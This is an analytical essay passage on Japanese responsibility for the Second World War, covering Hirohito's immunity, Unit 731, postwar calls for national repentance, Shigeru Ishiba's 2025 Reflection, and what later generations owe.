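Emperor Hirohito was the supreme commander of the army and navy. The American government and General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, protected him from indictment and even from testifying, because they thought the country would be easier to control with him on the throne. Tanaka describes how the occupation presented Hirohito as a man whom the generals had manipulated, but who then bravely made peace. Bix, in *War Responsibility and Historical Memory*, instead portrays him as an active and powerful ruler with a central role in Japan's undeclared wars.

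The post's looser sense of guilt covers people who ordered or knowingly allowed the atrocities, so whether Hirohito was guilty in that sense depends on what he knew and what he could have stopped. If only people who were punished count as guilty, Hirohito was not guilty, because MacArthur decided not to prosecute him.

The other famous omission is Unit 731, the army's biological warfare unit, which experimented on living prisoners. American officials gave its scientists immunity from prosecution in exchange for their findings. BioEdge reports that an army task force concluded that the value of the data would "far outweigh" that of war crimes trials. The Americans also paid the scientists. Reed (2023) describes two memoranda from July 1947 that record cash payments and other rewards, which the historian Keiichi Tsuneishi found in the American archives in 2005. Several of the scientists later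 had eminent careers in Japanese medicine.

In 1949 the Soviet Union tried some members of the unit at Khabarovsk. Two men could therefore have worked side by side on the same prisoners, and under the restriction only one would be guilty, because the Red Army caught him while the other got home to Japan. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval staff in 1941, would not count as guilty either. He died in 1947, before the Tokyo judges reached a verdict, according to Creighton University. Requiring conviction by a fair court, one of the repairs to the restriction, would still clear him and the scientists in Tokyo.

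Punishment did not settle the question of guilt among the Japanese either. After Japan regained independence in 1952, campaigners demanded the release of the lesser convicts, and much of the public came to see them as victims of the war. By the end of 1958 all of them were free, and Nobusuke Kishi, a former minister in Tojo's cabinet, was prime minister. *Mutual Complicity* (2023) observes that this would have been unthinkable in France or Germany.

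### Everyone, or a handful

Three days after the formal surrender, Prime Minister Higashikuni explained the defeat to parliament in a speech that the New York Times printed in English as *Premier Higashi-Kuni's Address Before Diet on Reasons for Defeat* (1945). He saw little use in blaming one person or another. He said that everybody should reflect on his own conduct, "whether on the front or at home, whether in or out of the Government", and that the whole nation should repent.

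This sounds rather like the New Polis proposal, since Higashikuni wanted no hunt for culprits and asked everyone to start afresh with the lessons of the past in mind. But the proposal calls for collective responsibility alongside the guilt of those who committed and ordered the atrocities, whereas Higashikuni offered repentance in place of their guilt. He also addressed that repentance to the wrong people. He apologised to the emperor for having troubled his mind, thanked Japan's allies in "Greater East Asia", and spoke at length about lost shipping, the air raids and the coming shortages of food and housing. He did not mention the civilians and prisoners whom Japanese soldiers had killed.

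The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan's Defeat And Rebirth* describes the call as one for repentance by "100 million Japanese". Japan itself had far fewer people than that, but the empire had 100 million if one counted Korea and Taiwan. On its face, then, the slogan included colonised people among those who should repent of the war, together with their colonisers.

The Yomiuri-Hochi writer asked what the unemployed and the demobilised had to confess. He granted that the Japanese should be ashamed of having needed MacArthur to free them from the militarists. But he argued that the people were owed an apology, because their leaders had deceived, threatened and blindfolded them, then thrown them into ruin. By then Kijuro Shidehara, now prime minister, had told reporters that all the people were politically responsible. The writer objected that if 80 million people shared the burden, the criminals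 could escape. Arendt later made the same point about Germany. Even if responsibility does not shrink when more people share it, politicians could still have used the claim that everyone was responsible in a way that let the criminals escape.

The writer excused people in his own way. He called them "the injured" and said nothing in his article about the Chinese or about what newspapers had done to promote the war.

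The occupation soon spread a similar story. In December 1945 it made every national newspaper print a series of articles on the history of the war, and the national broadcaster ran a weekly radio programme called "This is the Truth". According to Tanaka, both blamed a handful of military leaders who had hidden the facts from the public, and neither mentioned Japan's colonial rule of Korea and Taiwan. He argues that the Japanese came to see themselves as pitiable victims, like their emperor, and so felt little need to think about what their country had done in Asia.

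If Tanaka is right, this is the best historical evidence for the post's claim that naming the guilty excuses everyone else, but it is not conclusive. The bombing of Japanese cities would have made people feel like victims whatever the radio told them, and Tanaka himself thinks many surviving soldiers felt too guilty towards their dead friends to think much about anyone else's dead. The occupation also told the public that they had been deceived, which gave them another excuse. A list of culprits that included the emperor and the newspaper owners, together with a frank account of who had cheered for the war, might have had a different effect.

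### Ishiba's question

On 10 October 2025, in his last days in office, Ishiba published *On the 80th anniversary of the end of the war*, a long essay, which he called a Reflection, on why Japan had gone to war. Earlier prime ministers had issued cabinet-approved statements on the 50th, 60th and 70th anniversaries. The Japan Times reported that Ishiba wrote in a personal capacity, without cabinet approval, because conservatives in his party did not want him to write anything.

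Ishiba began with a sentence in Shinzo Abe's 2015 statement, which said that Japan's political system "could not serve as a brake" on its attempts to solve its problems by force. Abe had not said why. Ishiba pointed out that a research institute set up by the cabinet had predicted before the war that Japan would inevitably lose. The leaders knew how bad the odds were and went to war anyway. Ishiba looked for the explanation in five areas.

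| Where | What went wrong, in Ishiba's account |
|---|---|
| Constitution | The military command was independent of the cabinet, and the prime minister had no authority over his fellow ministers. Elder statesmen, and then the political parties, held the system together informally until they no longer could. |
| Government | In 1930 the opposition joined elements of the navy in attacking a disarmament treaty. In 1935 it attacked a scholar's theory that the emperor was an organ of the state, and the cabinet gave in to the military and repudiated the theory. |
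| Parliament | In 1940 it expelled Takao Saito, who had asked what the war in China was for, by 296 votes to 7. It passed military budgets in secret sittings without seeing a breakdown. |
| Press | Newspapers turned to supporting the war because it sold. |
| Intelligence | The government was negotiating an alliance with Germany against the Soviet Union in 1939 when the two signed a pact. The cabinet resigned in bewilderment. |

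This is very close to a collective failure. The outcome was ruinous for the Japanese, and Ishiba mentions the Depression and foreign tariffs but doesn't treat them as a full explanation. Many people contributed, and none of the contributions he lists would have been enough to cause the war. But the post's definition also requires each contribution to be necessary, and not all of these were. Had parliament kept Saito, the army would almost certainly have stayed in China. The NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set) fits Ishiba's account much better, including the 296 votes.

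Ishiba's conclusions, like the post's, are also more about better practices than about culprits. Japan now has civilian control of its armed forces, but he warns that such systems "serve no purpose" unless people run them properly. He therefore says that politicians must resist populism, newspapers must not chase sales, and every citizen should reflect on the war. He writes that bold voices and reckless solutions gain ground where responsibility is unclear. Higashikuni had also asked everyone to reflect, but not on anything in particular. Ishiba describes who did what in 1930, 1935 and 1940, which partly answers the question the Yomiuri-Hochi writer asked eighty years earlier.

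Some members of parliament who voted to expel Saito may have been cowards, but they had an excuse, because they had reason to be afraid. Within fifteen years, ultranationalists and young officers had assassinated three sitting prime ministers, along with other politicians who tried to control the military.

### What Ishiba left out

Akahata complained that Ishiba showed no remorse for colonial rule and aggression, for which Prime Minister Tomiichi Murayama had explicitly apologised in 1995. Ishiba wrote only that he upheld the positions of previous cabinets. This let him endorse both Murayama and Abe, although in Akahata's view Abe had in effect abandoned Murayama's position. The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, noted that Ishiba did not mention South Korea or China. When reporters asked, he replied that he had simply inherited the expressions of reflection and apology.

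This has a reasonable defence. The Japan Times column, published two months before the Reflection, distinguishes Japan's responsibility to other countries from its governments' responsibility for leading about 3 million of their own citizens to their deaths. It argues that the three earlier statements had dealt with the first, but that nobody had properly examined the second. The columnist thought parliament should do so, and reports that the occupation authorities had discouraged it from trying in the late 1940s. An essay on the governments' responsibility to their own citizens need not repeat an apology to other countries.

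But the two are hard to keep apart. To explain why nobody could stop the army, we have to consider what it was doing and why so many people approved. In 1931 it was taking land from China. Saito, the hero of Ishiba's account, told parliament that war is a matter of the strong conquering the weak and that talk of a "holy war" should not distract the country from its long-term interests. The speech took courage, but as Ishiba summarises it, Saito objected that the war was unwise. A parliament that shared his view might have avoided a war Japan was bound to lose and still supported one it could win.

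The image of the brake has a similar weakness. Ishiba gives sections to the people who failed to stop the military but none to the military itself, and he mentions the emperor only in connection with the dispute over the scholar's theory. Akahata argues that these omissions are why he cannot answer his own question, since an emperor whom the law treated as inviolable allowed his officers to do as they liked. That explanation is too simple for the 1920s, when, as Ishiba says, cabinets kept the military in check under the same emperor system. Still, asking why others failed to stop the military does not address who led Japan into war.

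### What people born later owe

Anyone who was 20 in 1945 would be 101 in 2026. With the wartime generation nearly gone, the part of the post's example that still applies is its claim that today's Japanese are responsible for doing better. The author's reason is that norms and institutions change slowly, so people born later still live by them.

In 2015 Abe said that descendants with no connection to the war should not be destined to keep apologising. Ishiba disagreed. In an August 2026 interview with Nikkei Asia, reported by the Chinese news site Guancha, he said that today's Japanese might not be the ones entitled to apologise, but that they had a responsibility towards Asia to understand what had happened. He recalled a visit to Singapore in 2003, when its former leader Lee Kuan Yew asked him what he knew of Japan's conduct there. Ishiba mentioned the sinking of a British battleship and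 the occupation of the city. Lee asked, "Is that all?" and told him that the two countries could not trust each other until Japan knew the rest.

Knowing about the war is a modest duty, and many people have not met it. Xinhua's *Japan needs strength to face wartime history head-on* (2026) describes a poll by the broadcaster NHK in which 48 per cent of respondents did not know whether Japan had fought a war of aggression against its neighbours, and only about a third agreed that it had. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in the finding, but the poll is Japanese. People who grew up with television dramas in which the war begins in 1941 are hardly to blame for not knowing about the invasion of Manchuria in 1931, but they are more to blame if they have the chance to find out and refuse.

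Ishiba's other argument is that Japan is still the same state. In a speech on 21 August 2026, days after his successor Sanae Takaichi had marked the anniversary of the surrender without expressing remorse, he contrasted Japan with Germany, where the Allies dissolved the last Nazi government. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, he said that Japan had never made such a break. The contrast supports his argument less than he wanted, because West Germany paid survivors despite the break. But continuity does explain why Ishiba, who was born in 1957, could owe Lee an answer when he visited Singapore as head of Japan's Defence Agency, since he spoke for the state that had occupied it.

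These grounds apply to different people. Suppose a woman whose grandfather was a Korean conscript in the emperor's army moves from Seoul to Osaka and becomes a Japanese citizen in 2020. She now belongs to the state that has to answer for the war, so her taxes may help pay whatever it still owes, and she votes for the politicians who decide what its schools teach about 1931. She also lives by the norms that, according to the New Polis article, people should improve. Nobody could sensibly ask her to feel ashamed of her ancestors' conquests, though her neighbour, whose family has always lived in Osaka, did no more to cause them than she did.
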